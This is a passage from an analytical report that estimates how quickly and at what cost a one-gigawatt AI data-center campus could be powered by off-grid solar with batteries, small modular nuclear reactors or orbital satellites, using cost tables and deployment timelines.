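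The study's estimate of around two years to operation is weaker. As Epoch AI quotes it, the estimate consists of one to two years for land and permits plus one to two years for construction. That adds up to two to four years, so two years is the fastest case. The researchers' later summary gives 12 to 18 months for a well-planned project with quick approvals. Paces sells software for finding sites and Scale Microgrids develops such projects, so both would profit if more of them were built.

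### The cost at 2026 prices

Published US prices for batteries vary widely. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses government projections for 2026 of $1,432 per kilowatt for solar farms and $477 per kilowatt-hour for four-hour batteries. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) gives $1,118 per kilowatt for solar farms and about $210 per kilowatt-hour for ten-hour batteries. Longer-duration batteries cost less per kilowatt-hour because they need fewer converters per unit of storage, but that explains only part of the difference in battery prices.

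| Equipment for 1 GW | S&P Global's prices | Government projections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW of panels | $5.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 16 GWh of batteries | $3.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Backup engines | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $11 billion | $17 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | 18 cents | 27 cents |

The figures in the last row include the total spread over 15 years at 10% interest, plus about $130 million a year for maintenance and gas. On the same terms, an off-grid gas plant running at full load would cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The solar design therefore costs 8–17 cents more, or $80–170 per megawatt-hour, which is several times the study's premium of $23. Financing at 7% over 20 years would narrow the gap, with the solar design at 13–20 cents and gas at about 9.

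S&P Global also estimated that powering a 627 MW data center in West Texas would cost $130 per megawatt-hour with solar panels and batteries, compared with $61 with a combined-cycle gas plant. The solar design has 4.3 times as many megawatts of panels as the data center draws, but it assumes average weather and would run short of power during several cloudy days in a row.

The premium is $0.7–1.4 billion a year for the example campus, or about $3–6 billion over the four-year life of the first chips. Leaving the hardware idle for 7 to 14 months would cost the same amount, so solar power would have to arrive at least that much sooner than gas to pay for itself. A shorter head start would be enough if we count lost revenue instead of hardware cost, because Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, estimates that AI data centers earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt.

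Newkirk and colleagues find that solar power's speed justifies its cost. They assume that a solar site takes 24 months to build, a gas turbine plant about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years. When they count the value of computing lost while waiting for power, solar with DC wiring is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if the gas plant takes three years. But they compare solar only with gas turbines and the grid. Gas engines and a mix of smaller machines could power the whole example campus in a little over two years, which would leave solar with little or no speed advantage.

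### Factories can make enough

| | Yearly amount | Campuses like the example it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, US factory capacity (mid-2025) | 55 GW | 11 |
| Panels installed in the US (2024) | 40 GW | 8 |
| Batteries installed in the US (2025) | 20 GW, or about 60 GWh | About 4 |
| Panels installed worldwide (2024) | About 600 GW | 120 |
| Panels, world factory capacity (2024) | Over 1,000 GW | Over 200 |
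| Lithium-ion batteries made worldwide (2024) | About 1,000 GWh | About 60 |

The US figures come from Epoch AI, but the 60 GWh also assumes batteries that run for three hours. The world figures are rough. Most of the world's batteries go into electric cars, but battery factories could make about three times as many as they sold in 2024. China has most of this factory capacity and installs more panels than any other country.

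On the slower trend, AI data centers worldwide will add 55 GW in 2027. Powering all of that with solar panels and batteries would take 275 GW of panels and 880 GWh of batteries. Idle factories could probably supply the panels, and could in principle make the batteries too. None of the power sources in the preceding sections has as much unused factory capacity.

### What slows these projects down

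Land costs little compared with the rest of the project, but a single site for the example campus may involve dozens of owners. West Texas is attractive because about 95% of its land is private, so developers rarely need federal approval. Elsewhere, local governments often restrict solar farms. MCJ quotes McWalter as saying that opposition tends to grow where several developers rush to use the same spare substation capacity. An off-grid developer can avoid those places, although it still needs roads, fiber and workers.

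Finding enough workers could be difficult in a remote county. Reinhardt estimates that a 500 MW data center needs roughly 5 million panels, so the example campus needs 10 million. Crews would have to install about 25,000 every working day for 18 months. According to Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand*, the Texas electricity market has added 28 GW of solar farms since 2020, or roughly 5 GW a year. The campus would need about as many panels as that entire market adds in an average year.

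Trade and tax rules mostly raise the price. Under a 2025 law, a solar farm that starts construction after July 4, 2026 gets the federal tax credit only if it is running by the end of 2027, so the campus would miss the credit for most of its panels. Batteries still qualify, but only if they contain a limited share of Chinese parts. A company in a hurry can give up the credit and buy from China, though customs officers may hold panels they suspect of links to forced labor. Tariffs matter more for solar and batteries than for transformers. An extra 25% tariff on $3.4 billion of batteries would cost up to $840 million, about as much as leaving the campus's hardware idle for nearly nine weeks.

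An off-grid campus also needs a different kind of inverter, the device that turns the panels' direct current (DC) into alternating current. Most inverters on the grid follow a voltage and frequency that large power plants set, but the campus needs grid-forming inverters, which set both themselves. If the batteries connect to the panels on the DC side, the inverters only have to carry the campus's 1 GW. Otherwise they have to handle the panels' whole midday output. Reinhardt notes that large solar farms have had trouble with sudden electrical disturbances, and that software to run millions of panels with an AI data center doesn't exist yet.

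A campus that ran on direct current (DC) would need no inverters. Newkirk and colleagues found that this cuts the cost of power by 18% on average. However, some of the protective equipment for their design, which sends power across the site at ±10,000 volts DC, is not yet on sale, so the first buildings would probably have to use alternating current (AC).

Financing is the last obstacle. The solar and battery plant would cost $11–17 billion, more than half as much as the campus's servers, while an off-grid gas plant costs about $4 billion. Lending is also risky because an off-grid solar farm has no other customer if the AI company leaves. The largest technology companies can pay from their own funds, but a smaller developer would need a long-term contract with one of them to borrow the money.

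### What companies have built or ordered

The best working example is a small off-grid site built by the data center company Crusoe, the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos. It stores its energy in used electric-car batteries. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that the first part was running in about four months and was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, so it was down for about 40 hours. Crusoe is expanding the site from 4 data center modules to 24. The site shows that the method works, but it is too small to test the problems of managing 10 million panels.

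pv magazine USA's *Inside the massive private power grids fueling the U.S. data center boom* describes another off-grid solar and battery project, in Tonopah, Nevada.

Batteries alone have reached a much larger scale. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image. At about 4 MWh each, they can store 2.9 GWh, nearly a fifth of what the example campus needs for one night. But the Memphis hub, Colossus, gets its energy from gas and the grid.

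Google has the largest solar projects. In July 2026 it agreed to back one in Arkansas that is due to have 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 GWh of batteries by 2029 (Johnson 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*). That is half the panels and less than a fifth of the batteries that the example campus needs, and the project will feed the regional grid, which can supply power at night. A site in the Texas Panhandle is closer to running off the grid. Google and the developer Intersect are putting a data center there beside more than 1 GW of wind, solar, batteries and gas (Patel 2026, POWER Magazine).

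### Why has no gigawatt campus chosen this?

In December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar, and none seems to have appeared since. Large buyers have mostly chosen gas. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, a sunny area with plenty of land. If panels and batteries were the fastest option, we would expect at least one large buyer to have ordered them.

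The 2024 study attributes the lack of large off-grid solar projects to habit, exaggerated ideas of how reliable the power must be, and the difficulty of financing the first one. These reasons are plausible for a small developer but less so for Google, which has the money and already builds solar farms. McWalter said in February 2025 that more than a dozen projects were using the study's model. Any that took 18 months from then would have opened by August 2026, but no large one appears to have opened.

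A better reply is that gas was easier to get when companies made these decisions. Gas equipment makers' order books have filled since then, and off-grid gas sites have had problems. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) reported that New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline for Project Jupiter in July, which could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* (Allsup, 2026) reported that some renewable energy developers think demand is slowly starting to move back toward them.

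Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that even the companies pushing hardest for off-grid sites now want a grid connection eventually. A connected solar campus could sell its midday surplus and buy power during storms. The company might therefore build with only enough batteries for one night and accept some downtime until the connection is ready.

The lack of large orders is still good evidence that solar power is slower or riskier than its supporters claim. It is weaker evidence about projects that start in 2027, when buyers will face longer waits for engines and turbines.

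### When the example campus would get power

The first 100 MW needs 500 MW of panels and 1.6 GWh of batteries. If the company buys private land in West Texas by mid-2027 and construction takes a year, the first 100 MW could start operating in mid-2028. The full 5 GW of panels would take longer, since Google's project, which is half that size, has a target date about three years after the deal.

The company could also combine 500 MW of gas engines with 2.5 GW of panels and 8 GWh of batteries. It would start on portable engines and need only half as much of each kind of equipment, but the engines would run most of the time and need a full air permit. In long cloudy spells, the campus would run at a little over half power.

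| Design | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Panels and batteries only, at full power perhaps 90% of the time | Mid-2028 (range early 2028 to 2029) | Early 2030 (range 2029–2031) |
| Half engines, half panels and batteries | Late 2027 (range mid-2027 to mid-2028) | Mid-2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) |

The combined design would take slightly longer than the mix of gas machines, but it would be less exposed to a shortage of engines. A solar-only campus would reach full power at about the same time as one with a flexible grid connection.

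## Building small nuclear reactors

A nuclear plant supplies firm power in any weather, needs no gas pipeline and takes up far less land than solar panels. But it takes a long time to build. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, produce about 1,100 MW each and took about ten years to build. Dozens of companies now hope to build faster by making reactors smaller.

### What makes a reactor small

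In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. The reactor is critical when this chain reaction sustains itself. A coolant carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 MW of electricity, and its maker builds much of it in a factory as modules that crews join on site. A microreactor produces up to 10 or 20 MW, and some could travel whole on a truck. Kaleidos, designed by the startup Radiant, fits in one shipping container and should generate about 1 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). The example campus would need four 300 MW reactors or a thousand the size of Kaleidos, not counting spares.

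The argument for small reactors is that factory workers get faster at a task they repeat every week, and can build the reactor while other crews prepare the site. But small reactors lose economies of scale. By a common rule of thumb, a plant's cost rises with the 0.6 power of its size, so a 300 MW reactor costs about 60% more per megawatt than a 1,000 MW one. If costs fall 10% each time the number built doubles, the 300 MW design matches the larger reactor's cost per megawatt after about 25 units. A 1 MW reactor starts out 16 times as expensive per megawatt as the 1,000 MW one, and would take about 5,000 units to match it even if costs fell 20% with each doubling.

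Valar Atomics, a California startup, wants to get both advantages by placing hundreds of factory-made reactors together on large sites. Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) reports that the company had raised $1 billion for this by August.

### From design to power

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design and early talks with the regulator | 2–4 years | TerraPower and Radiant |
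| Review for a construction permit | 14–18 months | Permits issued in 2026 |
| Building the first unit | About 5 years | TerraPower's schedule |
| Operating license | Mostly during construction | Separate review |
| Building a factory | 2–3 years | Rough estimate |
| Building each later unit | 2–4 years | Rough estimate, with no US example yet |

A company that wants to sell nuclear power in the United States needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). TerraPower, which is backed by Bill Gates, has got furthest with a new design. Its plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, will use liquid sodium as the coolant and produce 345 MW, slightly above the usual limit for a small modular reactor (SMR). It will also store heat in molten salt, which can raise output to 500 MW for a few hours.

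TerraPower's plant looks unlikely to supply power before 2031. The company applied for its construction permit in March 2024, received it in March 2026 and started full construction that April. ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* gives a completion target of 2030, three years later than the government first planned, while Nuclear Engineering International reports a construction schedule that runs to February 28, 2031. The plant still needs its operating license, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) carries a September headline that the construction firm Bechtel had stepped away from the project.

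ENR puts the cost of one plant at about $4 billion. Three such plants would power the example campus for $12 billion, three times the cost of an off-grid gas plant. The extra $8 billion equals the cost of leaving the AI hardware idle for 19 months, so even a reactor that arrived a year before the gas plant would be unlikely to make up the difference through speed alone.

Two other projects received NRC permits in 2026, but neither has a firm start date:

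- **Clinch River, Tennessee.** The Tennessee Valley Authority plans a 300 MW water-cooled reactor, the BWRX-300 from GE Vernova Hitachi. It is still negotiating with its partners over who pays if the first one costs too much.
- **Long Mott, Texas.** The chemical company Dow plans four 80 MW helium-cooled reactors designed by X-energy. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and start the plant early in the 2030s.

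### What the licensing reforms changed

Congress passed laws in 2019 and 2024 requiring the NRC to modernize its reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC had planned to spend 27 months reviewing Kemmerer but finished in 18, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower starts construction of 'first US utility-scale advanced nuclear plant'*. It finished reviewing Clinch River in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule.

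These gains came largely from running the old process better. The NRC issued Kemmerer's permit under its existing rules, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026). Modern Power Systems' *TerraPower wins first NRC permit for advanced reactor construction* credits the company's thorough paperwork and a responsive regulator, along with the 2019 law and the president's orders. The NRC also shortened its mandatory hearings.

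Saving nine months helps, but TerraPower will still need about seven years to get from application to power at its Kemmerer plant. If the NRC had approved the plant immediately, it would open perhaps a year and a half sooner. Construction now takes about three times as long as the review, so further licensing reform can't help much unless it also lets companies simplify construction.

X-energy expects its reactor to need an emergency plan for a radius of only 400 meters, compared with 16 kilometers for a conventional one, because a heat-resistant coating around each grain of fuel traps radioactive material. That would let a data center stand almost next to the plant.

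### Test reactors and power plants

The Department of Energy (DOE) can approve reactors for research and demonstration without an NRC license. Trump's 2025 order told it to get at least three test reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. Four made the deadline and a fifth followed in August:

| Reactor | Company | Place | First chain reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | Idaho | June 4, 2026 |
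| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | June 18 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho | June 30 |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho | July 4 |
| Groves | Oklo | Texas | August 5 |

Aalo and Valar built reactors faster than most people in the industry were used to. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Valar took nine months from an empty site, according to *US Nuclear Pilot Program Notches Second Reactor Breakthrough* (Wade, 2026).

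The tests were much easier than running a power plant, though. The first four reactors reached criticality at zero power, meaning the chain reaction ran but released almost no heat. Engineers can use such a test to check their physics calculations and control rods, but they learn little from it about whether the cooling system works or how the materials hold up after years at high temperature. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, wrote that "this is not electricity generation" in a post quoted in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026). Oklo's Groves is even further from a power plant, because it is a low-power reactor meant to prepare for making medical and industrial isotopes.

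Radiant is attempting the harder test, running its Kaleidos microreactor at full power for at least 150 hours with no operator intervening. Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026) reports that no microreactor has completed such a run. Even a successful run could last only about six days, while a data center needs power for years. DOE cleared Kaleidos for start-up on December 4, and Radiant had loaded half the fuel by December 7. The company plans to raise the power in steps before the full-power test, which it had planned for the summer, so it is already about half a year late.

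The first customers will mostly be military. Antares expects to have reactors in the field by the end of 2028. *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel 2026) reported in October that the company's first electricity-producing model was still under DOE review. The Army has agreed to pay up to $750 million for 15 Kaleidos reactors, according to NRIC's *Industry Accomplishment*. That is $50 million per megawatt including development, about 25 times the price of a gas engine. A remote base that now trucks in diesel may accept that price, but the example campus would have to pay $50 billion.

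Aalo is aiming at data centers more directly. It plans to use its reactor to power AI computers in a 2027 demonstration in Idaho with the data center company Crusoe (Patel (2026), in *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*).

### Small reactors in other countries

| Reactor | Country | Output | Construction began | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov (on a barge) | Russia | 70 MW | 2007 | 2019 |
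| HTR-PM | China | 210 MW | 2012 | 2021 |
| Linglong One | China | 125 MW | 2021 | 2026 (planned) |
| Darlington, first unit | Canada | 300 MW | 2025 | 2030 (planned) |
| Kemmerer | United States | 345 MW | 2026 | 2031 (planned) |

Russia took 12 years to build its first small plant and China took nine, about as long as Vogtle. China's plant, HTR-PM, then needed another two years of testing before it entered commercial service. Their small size didn't make these first units quick to build. The newer schedules of about five years are more encouraging, and China's is the most credible because it builds many large reactors in five to six years.

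Darlington will be a better guide for US buyers. Ontario's state-owned utility is building four BWRX-300s there, the same model as at Clinch River, for C$20.9 billion (about US$15 billion). If the fourth takes much less time to build than the first, that will be the best Western evidence that repetition speeds up construction, but it won't be available until the mid-2030s.

### Fuel and factories

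Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise this share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in thousands of centrifuges. Ordinary reactors use fuel with up to 5% uranium-235. Many new designs, including those of TerraPower, X-energy, Radiant and Antares, need between 5% and 20%, a grade called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Richer fuel lets a small core run longer before refueling.

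Russia used to be the only commercial supplier of HALEU. After it invaded Ukraine, TerraPower gave up on Russian fuel and delayed Kemmerer by at least two years. In mid-2025 the only US producer, Centrus, was making about 0.9 tons a year, while a gigawatt of X-energy's reactors would use roughly 5 tons a year. DOE has been distributing its own limited stock, including to Antares. In September 2025 Radiant signed a contract with Urenco. ANS's *The progress so far* (2025) describes it as the first public binding contract between a US advanced reactor developer and a commercial Western enricher. The government is also paying for new enrichment plants, which should start producing around the end of the decade.

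A buyer can avoid this problem by choosing a reactor that runs on ordinary fuel. The BWRX-300 does, and so does the 15 MW reactor that the startup Deep Fission wants to lower into mile-deep boreholes. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* reports that Deep Fission hopes to turn its test reactor in Kansas into a licensed commercial plant, but the company has passed only the first step of DOE's approval process.

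No Western company has a factory that makes reactors in large numbers. Radiant is the furthest along, with a definite plan for a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would eventually make 50 Kaleidos units a year. At that rate, it would take 20 years to supply the example campus. To supply it in one year, a factory would have to finish nearly three reactors a day. In KSL's *Valar Atomics' nuclear reactor reaches criticality in Utah*, Valar says that no one can design the perfect factory line on paper and that companies have to discover it by building hardware. That is probably right, so the first factories will be slow while their owners keep changing the design.

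### What AI companies have signed

| Buyer | Reactor company | Amount | Earliest power planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos Power | 500 MW by 2035 | 2030 |
| Amazon | X-energy | 5 GW by 2039 | Early 2030s |
| Meta | TerraPower | Up to 2.8 GW by 2035 | 2032 |
| Meta | Oklo | 1.2 GW by 2034 | 2030 |

These deals total 9.5 GW. On the slower trend, AI data centers will add that much in about nine weeks of 2027. Much of the total is a target or an option that the buyer can drop. Oklo looks the least likely to meet its date, since none of the three advanced-reactor permits that the NRC issued in 2026 was for an Oklo plant.

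The deals still help, because a reactor company with a large customer can raise money for a factory and order parts early. The deals cost the buyer little and could give it reactor power in the 2030s.

### Would reactors come in time for a takeoff?

If a takeoff starts in 2027 or 2028 and lasts two or three years, new reactors will supply almost none of its power. Even the Kemmerer reactor, which has its permit and two years of site work done, will take until about 2031. Restarting closed reactors could add about 2 GW sooner, but few closed reactors can be restarted. New reactors would matter if the takeoff began later, or if a shortage of chips or power stretched it into the 2030s.

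Supporters of small reactors reply that the first plants are a poor guide to what comes after. Once a factory has a licensed design, it can expand like any other factory. Suppose that factories deliver their first 100 MW of reactors in 2031:

| Year | Output if it doubles yearly | Output if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW |
| 2033 | 0.4 GW | 0.9 GW |
| 2035 | 1.6 GW | 8 GW |
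| 2037 | 6.4 GW | 73 GW |

Both columns assume extraordinary growth. Yearly installations of solar power, the most successful factory-made energy source, grew about 38% a year worldwide between 2004 and 2024. If reactor production grew at that rate, it would not reach 55 GW a year until about 2050.

The world connected 33 reactors to the grid in 1984 and another 33 in 1985, around 30 GW each year, so building reactors on that scale is possible even without AI. But utilities had ordered most of those reactors about a decade earlier, from an industry that already had trained workers and suppliers. AI could speed up licensing documents and perhaps design, but crews would still have to pour concrete, weld pipes and test the first units.

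The reply is therefore plausible for the late 2030s but weak for any earlier date. Even tripling every year would yield only 8 GW in 2035, less than half the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova ships today.

### When the example campus would get power

If the company picks a design that the NRC has already permitted at another site, it would need about a year to study its own site and prepare an application. A permit could come in early 2029, and five years of construction would bring the first reactor online in early 2034. Crews would probably start building the other reactors at intervals so that they could move from one to the next.

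| Kind of reactor | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| SMRs of about 300 MW | Early 2034 (range 2032–2036) | 2036 (range 2033–2039) |
| Factory-made microreactors | 2032 (range 2030–2035) | 2036 (range 2033–2040 or later) |

The dates for microreactors are guesses, because they depend on factories and fuel plants that don't exist yet. Either way, the full gigawatt would arrive about seven years after a mix of gas machines could supply it, and the campus's first generation of chips would already have worn out. The company could still start on gas and add reactors later. The developer Blue Energy is planning such a project in Texas and submitted the first part of its NRC application for a BWRX-300 in September 2026.

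## Putting data centers in orbit

SpaceX, Google and several startups want to put AI chips on satellites and run them on sunlight, which would avoid grid connections, gas pipelines and most local opposition. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million such satellites, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

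### The case for leaving the ground

In a dawn-to-dusk orbit, a satellite flies over the line between day and night. Earth's bulge at the equator turns the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it facing the sun year-round. The panels are always in sunlight except during short eclipses in part of the year, so the satellite hardly needs batteries. The panels produce about five times as much energy as they would at a sunny site on the ground. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, a 2025 design for 10 MW stations, adds that the satellites only have to send data to Earth, which is safer and more efficient than beaming down power.

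SpaceX describes its plan for orbital data centers as a first step toward a civilization that can harness all of the sun's power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Elon Musk also claims that space will offer the cheapest AI computing by about 2028.

The most interesting argument for orbital data centers in a takeoff is that satellites are identical and made in a factory. Every campus on the ground needs its own land, permits and pipeline or power line, but a company with a working satellite, a license and a reusable rocket can keep launching copies.

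### A gigawatt of panels and radiators

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. Panels that convert 30% of it produce about 410 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt needs 2.5 square kilometers of them. Cells this efficient use layers of gallium arsenide and similar materials, and they cost far too much to buy by the gigawatt. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites use cheaper silicon cells. At 20% efficiency, a gigawatt would need 3.7 square kilometers of panels.

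On the ground, air or water carries away the heat from the chips. A satellite has nothing around it to do this, so its heat can leave only as infrared radiation. The amount depends on the fourth power of the radiator's temperature in kelvins:

watts per square meter, each side = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The 0.9 accounts for a surface that radiates slightly less than a perfect one. At 300 kelvins (27°C), a two-sided radiator gives off about 830 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometers. At 370 kelvins, the temperature Musk says AI chips can run at, half a square kilometer would be enough. But the radiator has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow into it, so it would need more area than that. Heat from Earth increases the area further.

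### From kilograms to launches

Musk's plan assumes 100 kW of computing per tonne of satellite. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) uses this figure to estimate that a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take about 50 launches of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. That implies 200 tonnes per launch.

This target is very ambitious. An ordinary 120 kW rack of AI chips weighs about 12 kg per kilowatt, not counting solar panels or radiators. By van Berkel's figures, a Starlink V3 satellite weighs 2 tonnes and has 250 square meters of panels, which works out to 20–30 kg per kilowatt without any AI computers on board.

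| Mass per kilowatt | Basis | Mass of 1 GW | Launches at 200 tonnes | Launches at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Musk's target | 10,000 tonnes | 50 | 100 |
| 20 kg | Starlink V3 with 30% cells | 20,000 tonnes | 100 | 200 |
| 30 kg | Starlink V3 with 20% cells | 30,000 tonnes | 150 | 300 |

Engineers are working on lighter designs. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes sandwiching the chips between the solar cells and the radiator, so that one thin panel generates power, computes, and sheds heat. Nvidia and SpaceX have redesigned Nvidia's Vera Rubin computer for space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, December 1, 2026).

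### What launch would have to cost

The example campus would pay about $490 million a year for grid power, or $790 million for power from its own gas plant. Van Berkel gives satellites a life of about five years, so the company has to recover their cost in that time. At 10% interest, saving $490 million a year justifies spending about $1.9 billion at the start. Dividing by the satellites' mass gives the most it could pay per kilogram:

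| What orbit replaces | At 10 kg per kilowatt | At 20 kg | At 30 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | $190 | $90 | $60 |
| Off-grid gas power | $300 | $150 | $100 |
| Off-grid gas power, buildings and cooling | $760 | $380 | $250 |

The last row adds $9.2 billion of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, spread over 15 years.

SpaceX charges customers roughly $4,000 per kilogram to launch on its current rocket, the Falcon 9, which is far too much for orbital data centers. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025) estimates that the price may fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. At $200, launching satellites that meet Musk's target mass would cost as much as grid power, before counting the cost of the satellites themselves.

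The satellites will probably cost more than the launch. If they cost $1,000 per kilogram to build without the chips, which is roughly what Starlink satellites seem to cost, a one-gigawatt data center weighing 10,000 tonnes would cost $12 billion, including launch at $200 per kilogram. That is $3.2 billion a year over five years, compared with $2 billion a year for the gas-powered campus and its buildings. Over the five years, orbit would cost about $6 billion more, which equals the cost of leaving the campus's hardware idle for 14 months. Orbit could therefore still be worth the money if it delivered power 14 months sooner. It would also run up to 30% more chips per gigawatt, because cooling takes little power there.

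*When to compute in space* (2025) repeats a claim that electricity makes up 40–60% of a data center's yearly expenses. Those expenses can't include the chips, since the example campus's hardware costs about ten times as much as its power. Cheap solar power is therefore a weak reason to put data centers in orbit, and the case for doing so depends on how fast they could be built.

### What has flown so far

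According to Introl, the startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and planned a second satellite for October 2026. It raised $250 million in August. It also plans to demonstrate a prototype around the moon in 2028 (Boyle 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

Google launched the first satellite of its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (Ruwitch and Brumfiel 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). Google wants to test how the chips cope with the stress of launch and with radiation and extreme temperatures in orbit (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The experiments will last a year, so the full results won't be in until late 2027.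 Google has also booked a launch for more satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

These two satellites carry five AI chips, which draw a few kilowatts at most. The example campus's chips draw 440 MW.

SpaceX plans a much larger constellation, Starmind. Its first satellite model, AI1, should supply 120 kW of computing on average and 150 kW at peak, according to 胡 (2026), in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*. SpaceX plans to launch the first AI1 satellites in late 2027, after testing computing hardware on Starlink satellites.

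| Project | AI chips in orbit | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One H100 | Lunar demonstration in 2028 |
| Google Suncatcher | Four TPUs | More satellites, on New Glenn |
| SpaceX Starmind | No AI1 satellites yet | First AI1 in late 2027, up to a million satellites approved |
| Blue Origin | None announced | Application for 51,600 satellites |

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists the Blue Origin application. China wants an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

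FCC approval for a million satellites is weak evidence of how many SpaceX will launch. The FCC requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and the rest by 2040, as CircleID reports. A hundred thousand AI1 satellites would supply 12 GW. SpaceX has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Via Satellite (2026).

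### Will the chips last?

Fast particles in orbit flip bits in a chip's memory and gradually damage its circuits. Chips hardened against radiation are several generations behind ordinary ones. Google instead tested an ordinary TPU in a proton beam. With shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, the chip would receive about 750 rads over five years in orbit, a dose that Google considered acceptable, according to van Berkel. Error-correcting codes can repair most flipped bits. Radiation therefore looks manageable, although the shielding adds mass.

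Repairs are a bigger problem. Technicians replace failed chips in data centers on the ground, but no one will visit thousands of satellites to do so. If 5% of the working chips fail each year, 77% will still work after five years, and an average of 88% will be working over that period. Losing 12% of the campus's $20 billion of servers and networks wastes $2.4 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of launching 10,000 tonnes at $200 per kilogram. Operators can reduce these losses by running chips on the ground before launch to find the weak ones.

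A satellite's short life matters less for its chips, which would be out of date after five years anyway, than for its solar panels and radiators. These burn up with the satellite, whereas a substation on the ground can serve several generations of chips.

### Can satellites train a model together?

Van Berkel compared how fast 8,000 satellites could exchange results with each other during training with how fast 8,000 racks on the ground could. He assumed that lasers link the satellites at 100 billion bits per second, the speed Starlink uses. If the satellites form a cube, one half can send the other about 10 terabytes a second, compared with 28,800 terabytes a second for the ground network. He concludes that training a frontier model in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, and that competitive training in orbit is unlikely even within ten years.

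This is probably too pessimistic. Van Berkel assumes that the satellites process batches of only about a million tokens (pieces of words) between exchanges. Meta used batches of up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and in his calculation the slowdown shrinks in proportion as batches grow. Google proposes a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of 1 km, close enough for links of up to 10 trillion bits per second. With links that fast, van Berkel's cube would train at about a quarter of the speed on the ground even with his small batches. But Google still has to show that the links work in orbit, and 8,000 satellites would be far harder to keep in formation than 81.

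Running a trained model in orbit is much easier than training one there. Van Berkel expects that a single satellite will soon be able to run a model without fast links to other satellites. AI systems doing research would need a lot of this kind of computing, so orbital chips could be useful in a takeoff even if all training stayed on the ground.

### Debris and burning satellites

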